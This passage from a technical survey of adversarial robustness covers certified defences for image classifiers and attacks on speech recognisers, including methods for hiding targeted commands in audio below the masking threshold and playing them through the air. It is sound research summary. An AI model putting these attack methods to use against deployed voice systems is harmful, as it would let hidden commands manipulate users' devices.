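The weak inputs behave like the 10,000 weak pixel clues in the earlier linear example. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of their average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time, but an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can reduce this to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

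No classifier can combine the advantages of both. When the attacker shifts the weak inputs by 2η and leaves a correct x₁ unchanged, the result looks exactly like a natural example from the other class whose x₁ is wrong. A very accurate classifier must assign such natural examples to the other class, so it mislabels the attacked example. Examples with a correct x₁ are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

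More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution. But the proof depends on x₁ being wrong 5% of the time and on no other clue being robust. If x₁ were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. The theorem therefore shows that a trade-off can exist, but not that photographs have one.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST. They trained ordinary linear classifiers using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, and the classifiers were robust without adversarial training. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images, as it did for Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, but that this benefit disappears as the training set grows.

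### Attacks outside the training budget

A network trained with PGD usually resists other attacks within the same L-infinity budget nearly as well. Outside that budget, it may be much less robust. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply against attacks with a slightly larger budget.

Changing the norm causes a similar problem. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 covers every perturbation with an L2 length up to 0.031. But an L2 attacker with the common budget of 0.5 can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the largest change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms for ten robust CIFAR-10 models.

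Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network also seemed to resist large L2 perturbations. This may have been partly because the attack was weak, since a better search later found many more L2 adversarial examples for a digit classifier with L-infinity training. Training can include several kinds of attack, but each one adds computation, and the designer must know in advance which kinds matter. For changes other than small pixel perturbations, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training helped ResNet50 networks with new changes of structure but not with new distributions of colour.

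### The demand for more data

Adversarial training also overfits the training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so most of its failure to generalise was in robustness.

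They proved that a shortage of data can cause such a gap. In their model, an input from class y has d values and equals the class average, yθ, plus independent normal noise. The entries of θ have typical size 1, and the noise has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

A single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weight vector w. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small correct parts add up over all d input coordinates to a score of about d, which exceeds the random variation if the noise is not too strong.

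However, an attacker can exploit the noise in the weights. The attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, or roughly εdσ, which exceeds d once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces both the noise in the weights and the effect of the attack by a factor of √n. The learner therefore needs at least about ε²σ² examples, a number proportional to ε²√d.

With a fixed perturbation budget and 10,000 input dimensions, robust learning needs on the order of 100 times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from that logarithmic factor, no learning algorithm can do better.

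A second model shows how much this depends on the data. Each input coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no extra data. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, which helps explain why robustness was much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

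Neither model shows how many photographs a robust classifier needs. The gains from synthetic images suggest that a shortage of information was not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. The generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, so they added no new photographs. The theorem covers every learning algorithm, including one that first trains a generator, so synthetic images could not overcome such a shortage. Earlier methods must have missed useful information in the original 50,000 images.

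### The demand for more parameters

Small networks may be unable to learn a robust classifier. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, they gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a general version of this demand in 2021. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training labels in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels would allow without memorising it. Its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, must then be at least about

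√(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting the labels takes only about n parameters, but fitting them with a gentle slope takes about nd. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude from results like these that robust training needs both a lot of data and a lot of parameters.

The theorem assumes noisy labels, bounded parameters that affect the output smoothly, and inputs that satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, as points on a high-dimensional sphere do. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. If only about 20 dimensions matter, as one estimate for natural images suggests, nd is only about one million. Because these values are so far apart, the law gives little practical guidance on network size.

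Under the law, a network must be large to fit noisy labels without steep slopes, but size alone is not enough. Ordinary training usually produces steep slopes even in large networks. The law also does not rule out a small robust classifier that leaves some noisy labels unfitted, or one that is steep only far from real images.

Zimmerli and his co-authors found that, across 36 vision models, attack success fell by an average of 13.4% for a tenfold increase in model size and 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. The models differed in design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

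### Whether the accuracy trade-off is fundamental

The argument for a fundamental trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is based on a theorem by Tsipras and colleagues and on how consistently clean accuracy falls in robust models. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with an ordinary design, and only two had higher clean accuracy than their match, each by about 0.4 points. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that photographs contain fragile clues that help to predict the label. If so, a robust network has to give up some of them.

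However, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose by 30 points, while the clean accuracy of the leading networks rose by 6.5 points. The leaderboard also includes a combination of an ordinary and a robust network that has 95.19% clean accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network listed there, and 69.71% robust accuracy. These gains would have been impossible if the 2017 network had been close to a fundamental limit.

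Photographs of different objects nearly always differ by far more than 16 brightness steps in at least one pixel value. The regions within eight steps of each photograph therefore don't overlap, so some function could label all of them correctly. The difficulty is learning one that also works on new photographs.

Most of the observed loss on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from limited data, network design and training methods. A small part may be unavoidable at 8/255, because a few perturbations of that size change what people see, as in the invalid images. That part should grow with the budget, since larger perturbations can make more images look convincingly like another class.

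## Guarantees that can be proved

Even if every known attack on an image fails, a better attack may succeed. A certificate rules this out for perturbations up to a stated size, called the certified radius, by proving that none of them changes the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

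Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a model can be robust or certifiable without being both. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. They also stress that a certificate proves an answer is stable but not that it is correct, so a model that confidently labels a dog as a cat can be certified to give the same wrong label to every nearby image.

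*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes yes-or-no guarantees, which end in a proof or a counterexample, from approximate guarantees, which bound the answer, and statistical guarantees, which allow a stated chance of error.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee and works with any classifier. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible L2 guarantee for this vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ per value and the classifier gives class A to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half. The vote then returns A for every input within an L2 distance of

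R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the two-class form. With more classes, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the probability of the runner-up. Since q is at most 1 − p, the two-class form never overstates the radius.

To see why it holds, suppose an attacker moves the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Nothing is known about the classifier except p, so the proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes. This turns out to be a linear one, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and a share p of the original cloud on A's side. After the move, A's share is

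Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least this share. Because the linear classifier could be the real one, no larger radius follows from p alone.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. After a perturbation of length 0.3, A's share would still be at least 87%.

Ford and colleagues use the same formula to estimate an image's distance from the boundary, but their estimate assumes that the boundary is nearly flat. The guarantee for the vote doesn't need that assumption. The underlying network may still have adversarial examples very close to the image, but they rarely affect the vote, because the noise moves a 150,528-value image by a distance of about 97 and the attacker can move it by only 0.58.

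The network has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and his co-authors trained it with the same noise. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

### The cost of sampling

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimated it:

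1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for p that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider even this too high for security-critical uses, although classifiers make ordinary errors far more often.

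The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower limit for p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A hundred times as many copies would raise the radius only to 4.8σ.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Cohen and his co-authors certified 500 images. At that rate, all 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the time nearly tenfold by using a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise.

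A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. But an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the program abstains.

### Why smoothing weakens in the L-infinity norm

If an attacker changes each of d values by e, the perturbation has an L2 length of e√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. For an image with 150,528 values, the L2 radius of 0.58 shrinks to an L-infinity radius of 0.0015, or 0.4 of a brightness step. An 8-bit file cannot store so small a change, so the L-infinity guarantee covers no stored image except the original. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same L2 radius guarantees an L-infinity radius of 2.7 steps.

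Other kinds of noise help very little. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input values, with standard deviation σ. They proved that the L-infinity radius is at most

(σ / (2√2·√d)) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q)

With p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this is about three times the radius for normally distributed noise. In the example, it comes to 1.2 brightness steps. Uniform noise is much worse, because its L-infinity radius shrinks like 1/d.

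In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extended the result to noise of any distribution. For the guarantee to hold for every classifier, the noise on nearly all pixels must grow like √d. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the image. To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with p = 0.99, normally distributed noise needs a standard deviation of 0.75 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 for a 224-by-224 image, the latter about five times the range from black to white.

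The theorems don't determine how much a classifier can recover from a noisy image. Cohen and his co-authors observed that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 32-by-32 one and reduces the noise from 5.2 to 0.75. The large image is then no harder to certify than a CIFAR-10 image, but finer detail is lost.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the certified L2 radius that also contains a factor of 1/√d. For normally distributed noise, another factor in the bound grows like √d and cancels it. The bound is then about 5σ in any dimension, which is larger than any radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

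### Exact verification

Other methods analyse the network's calculations. A rectified linear unit is active when it passes on its input and inactive when it outputs zero. If every unit stayed in the same state for all perturbations in the budget, the network would be linear over that budget and easy to check. But many units may change state from one perturbation to another, and fifty such units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Exact verification of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

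Modern verifiers first calculate a quick bound on the scores. If this is inconclusive, they pick a unit that could be active or inactive and calculate tighter bounds for each case. With enough time, they find either a proof or an adversarial example.

In practice, verifiers often run out of time, even on small networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A leading verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, could not prove that the network was robust on any of the first ten images, though it may well be robust on some of them.

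Verification is slow even for networks trained to make it easier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, spent 1,311 hours verifying the best CIFAR-10 networks from one training method and 1,585 hours on those from another. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the totals fell to 208 and 227 hours, and the comparison between methods did not change.

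### Interval and convex bounds

Verification is faster with approximate bounds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the image is certified.

Suppose an input value x can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Two hidden units each copy x, and the network's score is the first unit minus the second, plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But the interval method uses only the range of each unit, 0.4 to 0.6, so its lower bound is −0.2 for their difference and −0.1 for the score. It therefore cannot certify that the score stays positive.

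Convex bounds avoid this error by tracking how each unit depends on the input, so the two copies of x cancel. They are inexact only for units that could be either active or inactive. If such a unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, the graph of its output is a bent line that stays at 0 until the input reaches 0, then rises to 1. A convex bound also allows everything between this line and the straight line joining its ends. At an input of 0, the bound allows outputs up to 0.5, although the true output is 0. Such errors accumulate through the layers. Both methods can therefore fail to certify a robust image, but they never certify a vulnerable one if the program is correct.

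The bounds are usually too loose to be useful unless training has tightened them. Certified training calculates the worst scores that the bounds allow and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those scores. Interval bounds work better for this than convex bounds, even though they are looser. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so recent methods combine it with training on PGD examples. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, also uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to give the same probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while a second term in the loss keeps its interval bounds tight.

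### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

If a network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, its scores cannot change by more than L times the distance the input moves. In the L2 norm, the certified radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The factor of √2 accounts for the highest score falling while another score rises. Calculating this radius takes a single run of the network and no sampling.

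A wide gap between the scores guarantees little robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network gave a CIFAR-10 image a gap of 10.2, but moving the image only 0.07 towards the boundary closed it. For a network with a limited Lipschitz constant, the certified radius around the same image was 0.24.

Multiplying the bounds for separate layers, as Szegedy and his co-authors did, gives a very pessimistic bound for an ordinary network. Designers now build layers that make this product useful. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and activation functions that never increase distances, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

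Hu and colleagues replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with a simpler step that moves some of the internal values one pixel left, right, up or down. They proved that a convolution applied separately to each channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The simpler step let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

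The restriction still lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, their largest network had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 57% clean and 37% certified accuracy with smoothing in 2019, although their certificates had a small chance of being false and they tested only 500 images. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

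Errors in software can also invalidate a proof. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier whose reference implementation reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST for a model that had many adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance. A common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

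The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with accuracy under attack at the same L-infinity budgets. "Teacher" is the adversarially trained network used in AD-CERT, and SortNet is a network with a limited Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | none of 10 images verified |
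| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | none of 10 images verified |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.8% | not given | 40.4% |
| RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | not given |

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 33 points below the best accuracy under attack. Weak proofs explain little of this gap, since AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only about one percentage point below its accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the gap comes from making the network easy to verify, which lowered clean accuracy by 20 points compared with the teacher, a network of the same design. The RobustBench leader also benefits from its size and synthetic training images.

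Kaulen and colleagues found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. With careful tuning, the original interval method reaches 35.3%, half a point below AD-CERT. They also found that researchers often choose training settings using results on the test images, which inflates published accuracies.

Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network has 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42). Attack tests usually use an L2 budget of 0.5, so their results are not directly comparable. Synthetic images helped here too, raising a smaller version's certified accuracy at 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%.

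### Changes that a norm does not describe

A certificate covers every perturbation up to a certain size, but people do not judge images by the size of a perturbation. Brightening all 150,528 values by 1/255, which nobody would notice, has an L2 length of 1.5, more than twice the radius of 0.58 in the smoothing example. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows that change but does not allow shifting the whole photograph by one pixel, which can alter the values at a sharp edge by most of the brightness range.

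Some perturbations within the budget change what people see, as in the images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. A certificate at 8/255 would require the network to keep the original label even on such images.

Certificates can use other measures of distance. For text, Brau and colleagues describe one that counts the words or word pieces an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. This measure has a similar weakness, since inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

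## Attacks on speech recognition

Researchers began adapting image attacks to speech recognition in 2017. The attacker can still follow a gradient from the output back to the input, but the output is a whole sentence, and people judge the change by ear.

### From sound wave to sentence

A recording sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 values per second, each usually a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A ten-second clip has 160,000 values, slightly more than a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In most recognisers, a front end cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency, then passes the results to a neural network.

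Decibels (dB) express relative loudness on a logarithmic scale. An amplitude ratio of *a* corresponds to 20·log₁₀(*a*) dB, so −20 dB means a tenth of the amplitude and −40 dB a hundredth. Some papers compare the peak amplitudes of the perturbation and the recording, which corresponds to the L-infinity norm. Others give the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares L2 norms and is higher when the perturbation is quieter.

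The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

Many recognisers are trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that doesn't require knowing when the speaker said each letter. For every frame of audio, the network assigns a probability to each letter, to the space and to a special blank. An alignment is a choice of one symbol per frame. Merging its repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "aab––b", where "–" is the blank, becomes "abb". An alignment's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and a text's probability is the sum over all alignments that produce it. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

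Suppose a recording has two frames, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each. The text "a" can come from the alignments "aa" (0.36), "a–" (0.24) or "–a" (0.24), so its probability is 0.84 and its loss is 0.17. The number of alignments grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but dynamic programming sums their probabilities quickly. An attacker who minimises this loss for a chosen text does not have to decide in advance where each letter should go.

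The gradient also has to pass through the front end. Some earlier attackers worked out which features they wanted and then tried to invert the front end to get a sound. This is unnecessary, because each step has a simple derivative. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, give them for a typical front end:

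| Step | Derivative |
|---|---|
| Multiply each value in the frame by a fixed window weight | The weight |
| Fourier transform, a weighted sum with fixed coefficients | The coefficients |
| Squared magnitude, a² + b² | 2a and 2b |
| Logarithm | 1/(a² + b²) |

Multiplying these derivatives together gives the gradient with respect to the sound wave. The logarithm makes the front end far more sensitive to changes where the recording is quiet. Adding 1 to a squared magnitude of 1 raises its logarithm by 0.69, while adding 1 to 10,000 raises it by only 0.0001.

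### Houdini

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a recogniser that used CTC. They pointed out that a higher CTC loss does not necessarily mean more wrong words. The word error rate itself is a count and has no useful gradient, so they multiplied it by a smooth term:

P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) · WER(ŷ, y)

Here g is the network's score for a transcription, y is the correct text, ŷ is a competing text and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. As the competing text's score rises above the correct one's, the probability approaches 1 and the product approaches the word error rate.

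Attacks using this loss caused 2.3 times the word error rate of attacks using the CTC loss on 2,620 clips of read speech, at the smallest perturbation limit tested. About 100 listeners tried to tell altered clips from originals and succeeded 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Targeted attacks mostly failed. Even when the target sounded like the original, the output only came close to the target. An attack aimed at "a green thank saint frenzier" produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Cisse and his co-authors concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images.

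### Targeting any sentence

A few months later, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made Mozilla's version of the recogniser DeepSpeech output any text they chose. They adapted their image attack and solved

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·L(x + δ, t) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

where L is the CTC loss for the target text t, dB is the peak loudness and τ is a limit. Whenever the search succeeded, they lowered τ and continued until they could find no quieter solution. One example took up to 5,000 gradient steps and about an hour on a single graphics card.

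The experiment used 100 recordings, each with ten random target texts. Every attack produced its target text exactly. The perturbation averaged −31 dB, or 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude. In 95% of cases it was between −45 and −15 dB, with the loudest of these reaching 18% of the peak.

Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer recordings were easier to attack. One reason may be that erasing speech is easier than creating it. Carlini and Wagner could make the recogniser output nothing with distortion below −45 dB. In a long recording, the attacker can therefore silence unwanted sounds and keep those that suit the target. Making classical music transcribe as speech took more distortion, −20 dB on average.

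The CTC loss needlessly strengthens letters that are already right. In a second stage, Carlini and Wagner fixed the alignment they had found and stopped pushing a letter once it was the most probable symbol in its frame. This reduced the average distortion to −38 dB. But the attack worked reliably only on a recogniser that picks the most probable symbol in each frame. A recogniser that compares many alignments often produced text close, but not identical, to the target.

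### Single steps and the linear explanation

Carlini and Wagner also tested the gradient-sign method by moving a recording in the gradient-sign direction and, for comparison, straight towards a known adversarial example. The loss for the target text fell faster at first in the gradient-sign direction, but soon levelled off well above the value at which the network outputs the target text. They attributed this to the nonlinearity of the front end and of the network's recurrent layers, which pass information from frame to frame, and concluded that "linearity does not hold on the audio domain".

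The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a single step could still make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording wrongly if any wrong text would do. Single steps also usually fail at targeted attacks on images, so the difficulty may come from requiring a chosen output rather than from working with audio. Many frames must change together to produce a chosen sentence, and the first gradient is a poor guide to changes that large. The linear explanation may still explain why small perturbations cause transcription errors, but it does not explain how an attacker can get a particular sentence.

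### Hiding the perturbation from the ear

An L-infinity limit spreads the perturbation evenly over a recording, including passages where no louder sound hides it. People are much less likely to hear a faint sound when a louder one is present at a nearby frequency, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear, and an attacker can put the perturbation where louder sounds mask it.

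Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 hearing model to calculate a threshold for every frame and frequency. At each step of the attack, they scaled the gradient according to how much room was left below the threshold. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit in which a neural network estimates speech sounds and a separate search stage assembles them into words. They also used forced alignment to find the timing at which the target text best fits the recording.

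The table gives results after 500 steps. The word error rate compares the output with the attacker's text, so a lower figure means a better attack.

| Attack | Word error rate | Average excess over the hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 1.4% | 11.6 dB |
| Thresholds, with 20 dB of leeway | 64.3% | 7.0 dB |
| The same, with forced alignment | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |

Masking made the attack quieter but less reliable, and better timing restored some of the reliability. When Schönherr and her co-authors allowed up to 5,000 steps, 91 to 98% of attacks produced the exact target, depending on the leeway and on whether the recording was speech or music.

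In a soundproof room, 22 listeners transcribed original and altered clips with almost the same word error rate, 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody made out the hidden text. In a second test, listeners who could compare the versions directly usually rated the original higher, so the changes were audible.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold into the loss itself:

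L(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max(0, p(k) − θ(k))

where p(k) is the perturbation's power at frequency k in decibels and θ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording. The second term is zero when the whole perturbation lies below the threshold. Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, so they first found a small perturbation under an ordinary L-infinity limit. They then removed the limit and let the masking term shape the perturbation. All 1,000 attacks on Lingvo, a recogniser that produces its text one piece at a time, gave the exact target.

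Qin and her co-authors tested the audio on 80 online listeners, whose answers show how much the change of measure mattered.

| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard some noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When they heard an original and its masked adversarial version together, listeners picked the original as more natural 66% of the time.

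### Playing the sound through the air

These attacks feed a file directly to the recogniser. If a loudspeaker plays the file instead, the microphone picks up the direct sound along with echoes from the walls. The recorded value at time n is

Σₖ rₖ·xₙ₋ₖ

where the numbers rₖ, the room's impulse response, give the strength of the echo that arrives k samples late. If the echoes last 0.3 seconds, each recorded value is a mixture of about 4,800 earlier ones. This destroys a perturbation that depends on exact values. In simulated rooms, neither Carlini and Wagner's attack nor the masked version ever produced its target.

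An attacker who knew the room could include its impulse response in the gradient calculation. Since the room is usually unknown, Qin and colleagues used expectation over transformation, averaging the loss over random simulated rooms. They drew 1,000 rooms for the attack and tested 100 recordings in 100 new rooms. The speech recognizer produced the target text 63% to 65% of the time, depending on the loudness limit for the perturbation.

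Masking still partly works after a room adds echoes, because the room multiplies each frequency of the speech and the perturbation by the same factor. A perturbation below the masking threshold therefore stays roughly below it. But adding the masking term reduced the attack's success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for unaltered clips in the same test.

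The examples did not work fully when a real loudspeaker played them. Qin and her co-authors describe two other attacks from 2018 that did work through the air. The first handled phrases of only two or three words, and in one case its perturbation was louder than the original sound. The second hid commands in songs but changed the music significantly. Schönherr and colleagues note that its settings also had to suit the particular loudspeaker and recording device.

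### Whisper and universal perturbations

Whisper, a family of speech recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on up to 681,000 hours of transcribed speech and copes unusually well with background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether this robustness to noise also protects it from attacks. They compared it with a SpeechBrain model trained on far less data. The table shows word error rates under random noise as loud as the speech, and under a PGD attack whose perturbation has a hundredth of the speech's amplitude (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB).

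| Model | Parameters | No noise | Random noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The small Whisper model handled random noise much better than SpeechBrain but was about as easy to attack. For the large model, the adversarial perturbation did as much damage as random noise with a hundred times its amplitude.

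Targeted attacks on Whisper were difficult at first, mainly because the first piece of the output was hard to change. Olivier and Raj doubled its weight in the loss, and the attack then produced the exact target for 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model. These rates are rough, since they come from 17 recordings and a single target sentence. The multilingual models were harder to attack than the English-only ones, and the largest needed louder perturbations, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 dB.

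The multilingual models also have their own weakness, because they identify the language before they transcribe. Thirty PGD steps at 45 dB made the medium-sized model misidentify the language, and its word error rate on Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%.

Because the model chooses a language only once for each recording, a single perturbation can work across many recordings. Olivier and Raj optimised one 30-second sound to lower the average loss for "Serbian" over 70 recordings in seven languages. When they added it to new recordings at about 40 dB, the word error rate rose by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language, less than with perturbations made for each recording. The sound only degrades the transcription. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner had raised the possibility of a fixed sound that makes every recording transcribe as the same sentence, which would be a much stronger result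 because the sound would have to override different speech at every moment.

### Why targeted attacks rarely transfer

Targeted perturbations transfer very poorly between speech recognisers. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues report transfer rates near 0%, even between recognisers with the same design, training data and random seed. In their own tests on DeepSpeech, the rate stayed at 0% whichever part they changed, so they looked for the causes in much smaller models.

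Researchers trained five identical recognisers, each with about 250,000 parameters, to transcribe the spoken digits one to nine. Targeted perturbations transferred between the recognisers 42% of the time. The researchers then changed one part at a time and retrained all five.

| Change | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Learned layers replace the fixed front end | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent one | 88% |
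| One label for the whole clip instead of a symbol per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |

The form of the output had the largest effect on transfer. With one label per clip, adversarial examples transferred between speech models almost as readily as they do between image classifiers. With a symbol per frame, the second model's output has to match a whole series of symbols. Simple probability may explain the result for four digits. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer 0.42⁴ = 3% of the time, close to the measured 4%. At 42% per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts.

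The image result provides little evidence about ordinary image classifiers, because the researchers flattened each picture into one long row of pixels and put it through a front end designed for sound.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) offers a different explanation, that the perturbations in earlier tests were fitted too closely to one model. Its evidence includes the attack hidden in songs, which transferred to a commercial recogniser after its designers made the perturbation robust to random noise. The two explanations are compatible, since a perturbation with a wider margin for error should be more likely to make the recogniser output every intended word.

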